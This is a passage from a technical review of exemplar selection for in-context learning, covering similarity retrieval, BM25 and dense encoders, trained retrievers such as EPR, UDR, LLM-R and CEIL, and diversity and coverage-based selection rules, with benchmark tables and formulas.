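The best encoder depends on the task. The sentence-comparison encoder did better than the general encoder on all three question sets but worse on film reviews. An encoder trained on the sentiment of other reviews scored highest on film reviews, at 93.4%. On TriviaQA, exemplars retrieved with the general encoder did worse than random ones.

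When Liu and colleagues increased the pool for Natural Questions from 1,000 questions to 70,000, scores with nearest-neighbour exemplars rose, while scores with random exemplars hardly changed. A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match, but that doesn't help when exemplars are chosen at random.

Their examples suggest that neighbours helped GPT-3 in different ways. For a question about which garden the Mughal Gardens in Delhi are modelled on, one retrieved exemplar contained nearly the same question and the answer. Another question was where the Dewey decimal system came from. Its neighbours were questions about the origins of other things, unrelated to libraries, and two of the three answers were people's names. GPT-3 answered "Melvil Dewey" with these exemplars and gave the name of a library with random ones.

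In a third case, GPT-3 had to describe a basketball player's statistics from a table. It reported his points, rebounds and assists when the prompt included two retrieved descriptions of other players. With random exemplars, it reported only his points and added a university that wasn't in the table.

The Natural Questions result probably overstates how much retrieval can help with new queries. Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) found in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* that some of the dataset's test questions are paraphrases of training questions, so the pool sometimes contains the answer. But GPT-3 did more than copy, since repeating the nearest neighbour's answer scored about 24%, compared with 40.0% for GPT-3 using the same encoder.

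### The order of the exemplars

Han's choice to put the most similar exemplar last is common, but the evidence for it is weak. On Natural Questions, Liu and colleagues scored 42.8% with the most similar exemplar last, 41.6% with it first, and between 42.0% and 42.5% with three random orders. They suggest that GPT-3 may make better use of text close to the query. But on Web Questions and TriviaQA, they scored slightly higher with the most similar exemplar first. These differences are small compared with the gain from retrieval.

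Order can matter more in other settings. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering a set of exemplars with that of replacing the set. They tested 10 random sets in 10 orders each, mostly on open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they changed the order and 2.3 when they changed the exemplars. On maths problems, where the model writes out a solution, the choice of exemplars mattered about 46% more than the order.

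*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) may explain these mixed results. It reports that some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, give more weight to exemplars near the end of the prompt, while others largely cancel this preference. Shuffling 12 exemplars made no difference on average, but on half of the individual prompts it shifted the model's preference between answers by more than one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of more than 2.7.

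A developer with a fixed set can search for a good order. Li and colleagues found that testing 64 to 128 orders on about 250 sample questions was usually enough to get close to the best one. An order found this way may not suit other kinds of query, since the best order for one maths dataset did no better than a random order on another. With retrieval, the exemplars change with each query, so the developer has to rely on a general rule such as "most similar last". These experiments all used tasks with short or checkable answers, and Han didn't compare orders on open-ended requests.

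### Word overlap and dense vectors

Retrieval doesn't have to use embeddings. An older method, BM25, scores a stored query by the words it shares with the new one. According to *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), BM25 and cosine similarity are the two most common ways to score exemplars. The usual formula for BM25 is:

BM25(q, x) = Σ_{t ∈ q} idf(t) · f(t, x) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, x) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |x| / L) ]

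The sum is over every word t in the new query. Here f(t, x) is the number of times t appears in the stored query x, |x| is the length of x, and L is the average length of a stored query. The weight idf(t) is high for words that few stored queries contain, so a match on "periodic" counts for far more than a match on "write". The constant k₁ limits how much repetitions of a word can raise the score, and b limits the advantage of long stored queries.

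BM25's main weakness is that it needs nearly exact word matches. A request for "a verse about the noble gases" shares almost no useful words with "a poem about helium and neon". Dense retrieval methods like Contriever can match texts that use different words. They are called dense because they give each text a vector in which nearly every number is non-zero. However, a developer can see exactly which words produced a BM25 match, while *Dr.ICL* (2023) notes that a neural retriever is harder to interpret.

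The two approaches often perform similarly. Wang and colleagues compared them on 30 tasks, using the base model LLaMA-7B with eight exemplars. The table shows average scores across all the tasks and within five of the nine task groups. E5 and SBERT are general-purpose dense encoders.

| Task group | No exemplars | Random | BM25 | E5 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 tasks | 44.9 | 57.9 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
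| Factual questions | 29.0 | 40.4 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| Sentiment | 50.5 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| Summarisation | 17.5 | 38.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 60.0 | 56.6 | 66.1 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 66.8 | 67.2 | 62.9 | 64.6 | 64.2 |

Here too, random exemplars account for most of the improvement over no exemplars. Overall, the best dense encoder is less than one point ahead of BM25. Dense retrieval does better on factual questions and sentiment, and BM25 does better on paraphrases. On pronoun tasks, all three retrieval methods do worse than random selection, perhaps because two sentences with similar wording can need opposite answers.

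Other comparisons have had mixed results. Contriever found more of the relevant documents than BM25 on 11 of 15 search datasets in Izacard and colleagues' tests. But in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023), BM25 clearly beat Contriever at finding documents to help a model predict text. BM25 also beat SBERT in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (2021), where the task was to translate requests into a formal language. Exact words may matter more in that task because particular words often correspond to particular parts of the output.

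BM25 seems riskier than a dense encoder when the pool doesn't cover the user's task. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models exemplars from a different dataset than the test questions. On one logic benchmark, when BM25 chose exemplars from three other logic datasets, Gemma3-4B scored 19 to 20 points lower than with no exemplars. With a dense encoder, its score changed by between −2.3 and +2.0 points. The larger Gemma3-27B gained 6 to 12 points from both methods. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the gains to exemplars that share the problem's reasoning steps rather than its subject.

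### What similarity misses

One of Han's test prompts was a request for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line per element. Contriever's five closest matches each shared either the topic or the poem format, but not both. One was a question about the five elements with the highest boiling points. The other four were requests for poems about a king called Elon, an angry banana, infinity, and some friends who explode while buying bread.

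The user's prompt can match a stored one in at least three ways.

| Kind of match | What the user's prompt needs | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The first ten elements | One question about elements |
| Type of task | Writing a poem | Four requests for poems |
| Format of the answer | Ten lines, one for each element | No request with this format |

A similarity score combines all of these in one number, so you can't tell from the score which kind of match produced it. The boiling-point question and the banana poem can both score well despite having almost nothing in common. Choosing the highest-scoring exemplars also doesn't ensure that the set covers all three needs, and here four of the five exemplars met the same one.

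The model can sometimes combine partial matches itself. Han generated four answers with each model and printed a good and a bad one from each. Llama-2-13B's good answer was a rhyming poem that covered all ten elements, but it called boron a metal. Its bad answer only listed the ten names. The 70B model always wrote a rhyming poem, but one of its poems ended before neon. Han takes this as a sign that the base model can generalise from its exemplars, and the larger model seems to do so more reliably.

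Format also includes whether to answer or refuse. The exemplars retrieved for a request for insults included both refusals and normal answers, and the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

Matching the wrong feature can cancel out the benefit of retrieval. In *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, An, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied turning questions into database queries. One question was how many different colleges the players of a football team, Columbus Crew, came from. A useful exemplar would show how to join two tables and count distinct values, whatever its subject, but an encoder that compares wording will tend to find other questions about players and colleges.

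An and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question as a description of the operations it needs, then compared the descriptions using SBERT, an ordinary encoder. On Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, GPT-4 got 76.1% right with random exemplars, 76.7% with exemplars whose wording was similar and 81.3% with exemplars whose descriptions were similar. An older model, code-cushman-002, scored 72.2%, 67.6% and 74.5% respectively, so choosing by wording was worse than choosing at random. Both kinds of retrieval used the same encoder and differed only in the text it received.

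Choosing exemplars by similar wording can help. On part of COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas, text-chat-davinci-002 scored 59.1% with random exemplars and 78.5% with exemplars that SBERT chose for their similar wording. Rewriting the sentences as descriptions raised the score to 93.8%.

Similarity search is still a common first step, but recent systems often check its results. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) used an encoder to find the 20 nearest exemplars, then used a second model to estimate the probability that each one would help classify the query correctly. Selecting exemplars by these estimates replaced many of the top matches. With eight exemplars, average accuracy across five classification tasks was 3.3 to 6.3 points higher than with similarity search alone. The answering models had only 1 to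 1.7 billion parameters, and replacing exemplars didn't help on every dataset. But the results suggest that the 20 nearest often include better exemplars that similarity alone ranks too low.

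## Training a retriever to find exemplars that help

Similarity search relies on the assumption that a stored query close to the user's will come with an answer that helps the model. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, by Ohad Rubin, Jonathan Herzig and Jonathan Berant, describes a case where this assumption fails. The model had to break a question into steps, and the question asked for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. A retriever trained to match answers that share many words found questions about flights and airports, and the model got the steps wrong. Rubin and colleagues' retriever found a question about the code of the city with the most students, and the model got the steps right. Like the original question, that question ranks places by a count and then asks for a code. None of the questions about flights and airports asked for a code.

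Similar exemplars can do worse than random ones in maths, as on Wang and colleagues' pronoun tasks. In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with one, two, four and eight exemplars. On average, the model solved 46.4% of the problems with the nearest neighbours that SBERT found and 47.6% with random exemplars.

A useful exemplar makes the model more likely to answer correctly. Whether an exemplar does this depends on the model as well as on its text and the test input, so the direct way to measure it is to run the model. A learned retriever is an encoder trained on such measurements.

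### Labelling exemplars with the language model

Rubin and colleagues' method, Efficient Prompt Retriever (EPR), requires a pool in which every query has a correct answer. It produces its training labels in five steps.

1. Take one pair from the pool, with query x and correct answer y, and treat x as if a user had just sent it.
2. Use BM25 to find 50 other pairs whose answers share words with y. Testing every pair in the pool against every other would take too long.
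3. Put each candidate e before x, on its own, and compute the probability that the language model assigns to the correct answer.
4. Label the five candidates with the highest probabilities as positives and the five with the lowest as negatives.
5. Repeat for every pair in the pool.

The score in step 3 is:

s(e) = P(y | e, x)

The model doesn't have to write anything to produce this score. It reads y once, and the software multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.

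Rubin and colleagues then train two encoders, both starting from BERT. E_X encodes a query, and E_P encodes an exemplar together with its answer. The similarity is their dot product, sim(x, e) = E_X(x) · E_P(e). For a positive exemplar e⁺ and negative exemplars eⱼ⁻, the training minimises a contrastive loss:

L = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(x, eⱼ⁻)) ) ]

Each batch contains B queries, each with one positive and one negative exemplar. The other queries' exemplars also serve as negatives, so each query has 2B − 1 negatives in total.

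This loss is almost the same as Contriever's, except that the positive for each query is an exemplar that helped the model answer it. BM25 retrieved all 50 candidates for their resemblance to the correct answer, so the encoders can't separate positives from negatives by word overlap alone.

EPR needs the correct answer only during training. For a new query, it retrieves exemplars by ordinary similarity search, using its own encoders instead of a general one.

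### What EPR gained

Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three tasks that require turning ordinary language into a formal representation. In BREAK, the model splits questions into steps. In MTOP, it turns commands into nested queries, and in SMCalFlow, it turns requests about calendars, weather and places into small programs. GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, both scored the candidates and produced the final answers. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs.

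| How the exemplars were chosen | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| SBERT | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Retriever trained on word overlap between answers | 25.7 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Step 3 applied to the test question, using its correct answer | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

EPR beats the best alternative by 2.9 to 7.2 points. The last row shows how much better a retriever could do if it predicted the model's scores perfectly, but the method isn't usable because it requires the answer in advance.

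The scores are an imperfect measure of usefulness. In a test on BREAK with a single exemplar, the candidate with the highest probability led to a correct output for 33.3% of questions, while at least one of the 50 candidates did so for 53.6%.

A small model can do the labelling for a larger one. With labels from GPT-Neo, EPR raised GPT-3's score on MTOP to 62.6%, compared with 54.8% for the best alternative. Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on code, did no better on BREAK with its own labels (29.3%) than with GPT-Neo's (29.5%).

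Much of EPR's success seems to come from finding an answer that the model can adapt. Rubin and colleagues masked names and other details in the MTOP outputs and found that 84.5% had the same structure as an answer in the prompt. Of these, 71.6% were correct, compared with 23.4% of those with a new structure.

### One retriever for many tasks

EPR needs a separate retriever for each task, which is impractical for an assistant that receives every kind of request. In *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained one retriever, UDR, on about 40 tasks, including sentiment classification, summarisation and story writing. UDR adds a short instruction such as "Summarize the text" to each query and exemplar before encoding them, which helps it distinguish between tasks.

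UDR also uses more of the language model's feedback. EPR treats its five positives as equally good, while UDR learns from the full ranking. If the language model ranks candidate zᵢ above candidate zⱼ, in positions rᵢ and rⱼ, the loss for that pair is:

Lᵢⱼ = (1/rᵢ − 1/rⱼ) · log(1 + exp(sim(x, zⱼ) − sim(x, zᵢ)))

The first factor is a weight of 0.9 for the pair of candidates ranked 1st and 10th but only about 0.01 for the pair ranked 9th and 10th, so training concentrates on getting the top of the ranking right.

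UDR also improves its candidates during training. After each round, the current version of the retriever searches the task's whole training set for new candidates, and the language model scores them. This search can find helpful exemplars that EPR's BM25 step would miss because their answers look nothing like the correct one.

With GPT-Neo producing the answers, UDR averaged 73.2% on classification and multiple-choice tasks, compared with 68.8% for EPR and 57.7% for BM25. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method and measured the average score on three tasks. Training the retriever as EPR does lowered the average by 2.7 points, and removing the repeated search for candidates lowered it by 1.9. Training a separate retriever for each task lowered it by only 0.1, so sharing one retriever is convenient but explains little of the improvement.

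### Distilling the model's preferences

Wang and colleagues built a retriever called LLM-R, which learns from LLaMA-7B's rankings in two stages. LLaMA's raw scores are awkward to learn from because the candidates for some queries all score about the same, while those for others vary widely. So they first train a small "reward model" to tell highly ranked candidates from poorly ranked ones. It takes the query, the correct answer and a candidate together as input. They then use knowledge distillation to train the retriever to reproduce the reward model's scores without access to the correct answer.

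After one round of training, LLM-R averaged 65.7 across 30 tasks. Removing the reward model, so that the retriever learned directly from LLaMA's scores, lowered the average to 65.2. Keeping the reward model but hiding the correct answer from it lowered the average more, to 63.8.

A second round of training raised LLM-R's average to 66.5. The table compares that version with random exemplars and with the best of three retrievers that weren't trained on LLaMA's feedback (BM25, E5 and SBERT).

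| Task group | Random | Best of BM25, E5 and SBERT | LLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 tasks | 57.9 | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 50.9 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 56.6 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 67.2 | 64.6 | 70.4 |
| Summarisation | 38.9 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| Sentiment | 88.8 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
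| Reading comprehension | 58.1 | 60.6 | 59.0 |

Training helps most when the model has to choose between a few labels for a pair of sentences. LLM-R also beats random selection on pronoun tasks, unlike the other three retrievers. It adds almost nothing on factual questions, and on SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, it does worse than random selection. Many SQuAD questions share a passage, so LLM-R often fills the prompt with near-identical exemplars.

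PIQA, which asks how to solve practical problems, is the task most like an everyday request to an assistant. For a question about keeping a bathroom mirror from fogging up, LLM-R retrieved advice on tidying a filled-in eyebrow with concealer. LLM-R scored 81.6% on PIQA, versus 79.1% for random exemplars and 81.3% for BM25.

The benefit also shrank with stronger models. LLM-R beat BM25 by 7.4 points with GPT-Neo, 4.2 with LLaMA-13B and 0.4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last figure is only loosely comparable because GPT-3.5 Turbo is instruction-tuned and needed different prompts.

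### Re-ranking neighbours without correct answers

TopK + ConE, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, involves no training. It finds the nearest neighbours by embedding similarity, then ranks them by the model's conditional entropy on the query, which measures how unpredictable the query is to the model once an exemplar is in the prompt. For a candidate c and a query with tokens q₁, q₂ and so on, the software can estimate it as:

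H(q | c) = −Σₜ log P(qₜ | c, q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

The candidates with the lowest values go into the prompt. The idea is that an exemplar helps the model interpret the query if it makes the query easier to predict. The formula uses only the text of the query, so a developer can apply it to requests that have no correct answer. However, an exemplar may lower the entropy just by repeating the query's wording, and similarity search already favors exemplars that do this.

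Song and colleagues compared ConE with similarity search and with their own reranker, which uses a second model to estimate how likely each neighbour is to help. The second model was given the exemplar's label but not the query's. To avoid running this model on every candidate, they trained a small network to predict its scores and rankings from embeddings. The table shows average accuracy across five classification tasks with four exemplars. The last column shows results for the better of two versions of the small network.

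| Answering model | Nearest neighbours | ConE | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.65 | 59.29 | 63.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.44 | 73.75 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.47 or 74.80 | 75.95 | 79.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.41 | 79.68 | 82.39 |

ConE does about as well as plain similarity search. With Llama-3.1-8B, its score falls between the two different scores that Song and colleagues report for nearest neighbours. The small network does better with all four models. It also helps two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, but only by 1.8 and 1.0 points.

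The second model estimates whether an exemplar is useful in general, without any information about the model that will answer, so it can favor exemplars that lower that model's score. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.2-1B scored 89.7% with no exemplars, 58.8% with the four nearest and 57.9% with four that the small network chose.

### Searching whole sequences

Most of these methods score each exemplar separately, but the answering model receives them together, so their number, order and combination may all affect its answer. Trying every possibility is infeasible because a pool of 1,000 exemplars allows about 10²¹ ordered sets of seven.

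In *Learning to Search Effective Example Sequences for In-Context Learning*, Gao, Sinha and Das (2025) train a model to score whole sequences of exemplars. For each training query, they draw two random sequences that begin with the same exemplars, run the language model with each, and train the scoring model to predict which sequence led to the better answer.

The software builds a prompt by starting with no exemplars and adding one at a time. At each step it keeps the five most promising partial sequences and tries up to five continuations of each, a procedure called beam search. It can stop early, so easy queries may get fewer exemplars. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly on GSM8K and on TREC, a task of classifying questions by the type of answer they need.

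| How the exemplars were chosen | TREC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55 | 87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70 | 90 |
| EPR | 75 | 93 |
| Sequence search without access to the query | 79 | 92 |
| Sequence search | 85 | 97 |

Without access to the query, the search produces one fixed sequence for the whole task. On TREC, this fixed sequence beat both nearest neighbours and EPR, even though those methods chose new exemplars for every question. Adapting the sequence to the query added 5 or 6 points more. Choosing exemplars that work well together can therefore matter as much as matching them to the query, at least when all the queries belong to one task. Order mattered less, as shuffling the chosen exemplars lowered the score by 1 point on TREC and 2 on GSM8K.

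### Looking inside the model

PULSE uses the language model's internal activations to decide which exemplars are alike. A network called a sparse autoencoder converts these activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable pattern in the text, such as business news.

Hao and colleagues look for features whose activity correlates with better answers. They take 64 labelled queries and draw 32 random sets of exemplars for each. A set's utility U is how much it improves the model's score for the correct answer compared with no exemplars. For classification, that score is the gap in log-probability between the correct label and the most probable wrong one. For generated text, it is the average log-probability of the tokens in a reference answer.

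They then compare pairs of sets for the same query. ΔU is the difference in utility between the two sets, and ΔAⱼ is the difference in the activity of feature j. The feature's score over all n pairs is:

Sⱼ = Σ (ΔU · ΔAⱼ) / ( n · √(Var(ΔAⱼ) + ε) )

A large positive score means the feature is usually more active with the better set, and a large negative score means the opposite. Dividing by the spread of ΔAⱼ stops very active features from dominating, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. PULSE keeps only the features with the most extreme scores in both directions.

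Scoring every possible set this way would be too slow. The retriever instead compares the query with each stored query on the selected features, combines the result with similarity across all features, and penalises exemplars that resemble those already chosen.

With four exemplars, PULSE averaged 77.3% across four classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 73.5% for SBERT. On Llama-3.1-8B, PULSE averaged 80.8% and SBERT 78.5%. On GSM8K, PULSE averaged 51.4%, compared with 48.3% for CEIL, a method that also rewards diversity.

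It is less clear that the selected features cause the improvement. On Gemma-2-2B, similarity on these features alone gave 73.5%, against 72.1% for randomly chosen features and 74.7% for ordinary similarity across all features. The full method reaches 77.3% only by combining several parts, including the penalty for near copies. Ordinary similarity search lacks this penalty, so some of the gain may come from more varied exemplars.

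### When there is no correct answer

EPR, UDR, LLM-R, sequence search and PULSE all had a correct answer or reference text for every training query. Open-ended requests have neither, so anyone training a retriever for an assistant needs another way to measure how useful an exemplar is.

One option is to write a single reference answer and score each exemplar by how probable it makes that answer. Li and colleagues did this for story writing, and Hao and colleagues for composing sentences from given words. However, an exemplar gets a low score if it leads to a good answer that differs from the reference. If the reference is a poem in couplets, an exemplar that prompts an excellent limerick counts as unhelpful. The score may also depend heavily on style. Lin and colleagues found that base and fine-tuned models disagree mostly on stylistic words, so the exemplars that raise a reference's probability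 most may simply be those written in a similar style.

The other option is to generate an answer with each exemplar and have an LLM judge score it. Gao and colleagues note that their method could use such a score, but they didn't test one, and they say it is unclear how the method would perform on dialogue or creative writing. Judging also takes a lot of compute. Rubin and colleagues' procedure for BREAK involves about 2.2 million query-candidate pairs, and with a judge each pair would require a full answer and a judgement.

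A retriever trained this way would also learn any preference the judge has for length or formatting. It could then raise its scores by retrieving exemplars with long, heavily formatted answers, regardless of the request. If the judge misses a factual error in a response, the exemplar that led to the error may still count as useful.

It is unclear from the results how much training the retriever would help with open-ended requests. On one story-writing task, UDR scored 17.6, compared with 12.3 for BM25 and 9.3 for random exemplars. On news summaries it scored 21.2, barely above the 20.8 for random exemplars. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to summarise from its pretraining data, so almost any exemplar was enough to prompt it. The gain on general instruction following could be large, as in story writing, or small, as in summarisation.

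Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a retriever for open-ended instruction following with a base model. UDR's story tasks come close, but their queries all ask for the same kind of text, and each has a reference output. Hua and colleagues used an LLM judge to measure how much each exemplar helped a base model with open-ended requests, but they built a fixed set from the scores instead of training a retriever.

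## Choosing exemplars for diversity and coverage

Top-k retrieval scores each stored query separately, so it can fill a prompt with near copies of one another and leave part of the user's query without an example. When Han requested a poem about the elements, for instance, it mostly retrieved requests for poems on other subjects.

A more varied set only helps if the model can combine what different exemplars show. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* with a task in which the model joins the last letters of two words. Each exemplar included a written explanation with one step blanked out. The original GPT-3 base model got 16.0% right when every explanation left out the separate letters and 49.5% when every explanation left out the joining. With half of each kind, it got 56.5% right, close to the 59.0% with complete explanations.

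The effect was smaller on school maths problems that needed both addition and multiplication. The same model solved 13.5% with addition-only exemplars, 17.2% with multiplication-only exemplars and 18.9% with a mixture.

### Penalising near copies

The simplest way to avoid repetition is to subtract a penalty from any candidate that resembles an exemplar already in the set. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed this rule, maximal marginal relevance, in 1998 for ranking documents and writing summaries. If T is the set so far, the next exemplar is the candidate e with the highest value of:

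w · s(q, e) − (1 − w) · max_{t ∈ T} s(e, t)

Here, s is the similarity between two texts, q is the user's query, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 1, the rule is the same as top-k retrieval. Suppose the pool has three candidates.

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | |
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Top-k retrieval with k = 2 takes A and B. Marginal relevance also starts with A, since there is nothing yet to compare it with. With w = 0.5, the second round gives:

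- B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035
- C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25

The rule therefore takes C. B would win only if w were above about 0.81.

Ye, Iyer and colleagues used this rule to choose eight exemplars with explanations from pools of 512. The table shows how Codex's accuracy changed with w on three tasks: GSM8K, ECQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense) and E-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

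| w | GSM8K | ECQA | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (diversity only) | 63.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.2 | 65.9 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| 0.5 | 68.2 | 78.1 | 77.8 |
| 0.8 | 66.9 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| 1.0 (top-k) | 66.7 | 75.9 | 75.6 |

Weighting relevance and diversity equally did about as well as any other setting, and the benefit disappeared when relevance had too little weight. Across three models and two measures of similarity, marginal relevance beat top-k in 15 of 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. It lost the other three, all on E-SNLI, by half a point or less. The gains were consistent but small, and none of the three models was a plain base model.

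### Scoring a set with a determinant

Marginal relevance compares each candidate only with the exemplar it resembles most. A determinantal point process instead gives a single score to a whole set. It starts from a matrix L with a row and a column for every candidate. In the version that Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, describe, the entry for candidates i and j is:

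L_ij = r_i · k(i, j) · r_j

The relevance r measures how well a candidate matches the query, and k(i, j) is the similarity between two candidates. The probability of choosing a set S is proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to S. For two exemplars, each with a similarity of 1 to itself, this is:

det(L_S) = r_i² · r_j² · (1 − k(i, j)²)

One can picture each exemplar as an arrow whose length is its relevance. The more similar two exemplars are, the smaller the angle between their arrows. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two arrows form. Long arrows that point almost the same way enclose very little area, so two relevant but very similar exemplars have a small determinant.

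For the three candidates above, the scores are:

- A with B: 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.061
- A with C: 0.90² × 0.70² × (1 − 0.20²) ≈ 0.381

A with C scores about six times as high, so this rule also avoids the near copy.

Different tasks need different amounts of diversity, so Ye, Wu and colleagues use a second version with an adjustable factor λ, where K_S contains only the similarities between exemplars:

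score(S) = (1/λ) · Σ_{i ∈ S} r_i + log det(K_S)

A smaller λ gives relevance more weight. The values tested were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. In the worked example, A with C scores higher than A with B at 0.1 (15.96 against 15.47), but A with B scores higher at 0.05 (33.27 against 31.96). A determinantal rule can therefore still return near copies if its settings favour relevance strongly enough.

Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the software narrows the pool to about 100 nearest neighbours and then adds exemplars one at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most.

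#### Training on sets

Ye, Wu and colleagues also trained the encoders that supply the similarities. Their method, CEIL, starts from EPR's encoders, which were trained on how useful each exemplar was on its own. For each training query, they drew 50 random sets of 16 exemplars from the nearest neighbours and measured how probable each set made the correct answer. They then trained the encoders to score the more helpful sets higher than the less helpful ones.

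With GPT-Neo as the answering model, CEIL averaged 56.8% across 12 datasets, compared with 53.4% for EPR. CEIL with four exemplars also mostly did better than EPR with 32. But CEIL changes both the encoders and the selection rule, and results on six of the datasets let us separate the effects of these changes. The table shows the averages.

| Encoders | Top-k | Determinantal selection |
|---|---|---|
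| BERT, with no further training | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| EPR | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| CEIL | 60.3 | 60.7 |

Most of CEIL's improvement comes from training its encoders on sets of exemplars, since those encoders did nearly as well with ordinary top-k retrieval. With plain BERT embeddings, selecting exemplars by determinant did not help.

A more recent test with untrained embeddings also had mixed results. Hao and colleagues drew random sets of exemplars and used different scores to choose the best set for each query. On four classification tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, a determinantal score beat SBERT similarity by 0.9 to 1.5 points with two, four and eight exemplars. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 1.2 points better with four exemplars but worse with two and eight.

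### Covering the parts of a query

Both rules favor exemplars that differ from one another, even when the differences are irrelevant to the query. Coverage-based selection instead checks whether each part of the query has a matching exemplar. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, by Shivanshu Gupta, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh, gives this example request to a calendar program: "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow."

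In one example, the model had to write a program that looked up a person's manager. Similarity search selected two requests for a meeting with Jim tomorrow as exemplars. Neither included the command for looking up a manager, and the model wrote an incorrect program. Coverage-based selection replaced one of them with a request for a meeting with "Doug and his boss", which was less similar overall but had the missing command in its answer. With this exemplar, the model wrote the correct program.

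The coverage of a set Z is:

cover(q, Z) = Σ_{s ∈ parts of q} max_{z ∈ Z} c(s, z)

The function c(s, z) measures how well exemplar z matches part s of the query. Because of the maximum, only the best match in the set counts for each part. The scores below are made up to show the calculation.

| Exemplar | "with Jim" | "his manager" | "for tomorrow" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
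| Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Schedule a meeting with Doug and his boss for next week | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The first two exemplars have the highest totals, but together they still cover only 2.2. The first and third together cover 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.9. A near copy adds nothing to the score, whereas under marginal relevance it would lower it. An exemplar that differs from the others but matches no part of the query also adds nothing.

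In practice, the "parts" are the tokens of the query. An encoder gives each token a vector that depends on its context, and c is the similarity between that vector and the closest token vector in the exemplar. "Manager" can therefore match "boss". Gupta and colleagues call the measure BERTScore-Recall (BSR) when it ranks individual exemplars and Set-BSR when it scores a set.

The software builds the set greedily:

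1. Add the exemplar that raises the coverage most.
2. Repeat until no exemplar raises it any further.
3. If there is still room in the prompt, set the coverage back to zero and start covering the query again with the remaining exemplars.

A greedy search may not find the best set, but it always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best score. This guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that an exemplar adds less the more the set already covers.

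Gupta and colleagues tested the method mainly on semantic parsing, which means translating ordinary language into formal expressions such as database queries. The table shows average accuracy with eight exemplars.

| Selection method | GPT-Neo | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.5 | 9.8 | 13.0 | 20.7 |
| Cosine similarity | 28.8 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 53.4 |
| EPR | 38.3 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 58.5 |
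| CEIL | 38.1 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| BSR, one exemplar at a time | 34.1 | 46.5 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
| Set-BSR | 35.8 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 70.3 |

EPR and CEIL did best with GPT-Neo, which supplied their training signal. Set-BSR, which needs no such training, did best with the other three models. Its lead over cosine similarity grew from 7.0 points with GPT-Neo to 16.9 with Codex. Stronger models may be better at combining pieces from different exemplars, though the learned retrievers also lose some of their advantage when the answering model changes.

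### New combinations of familiar parts

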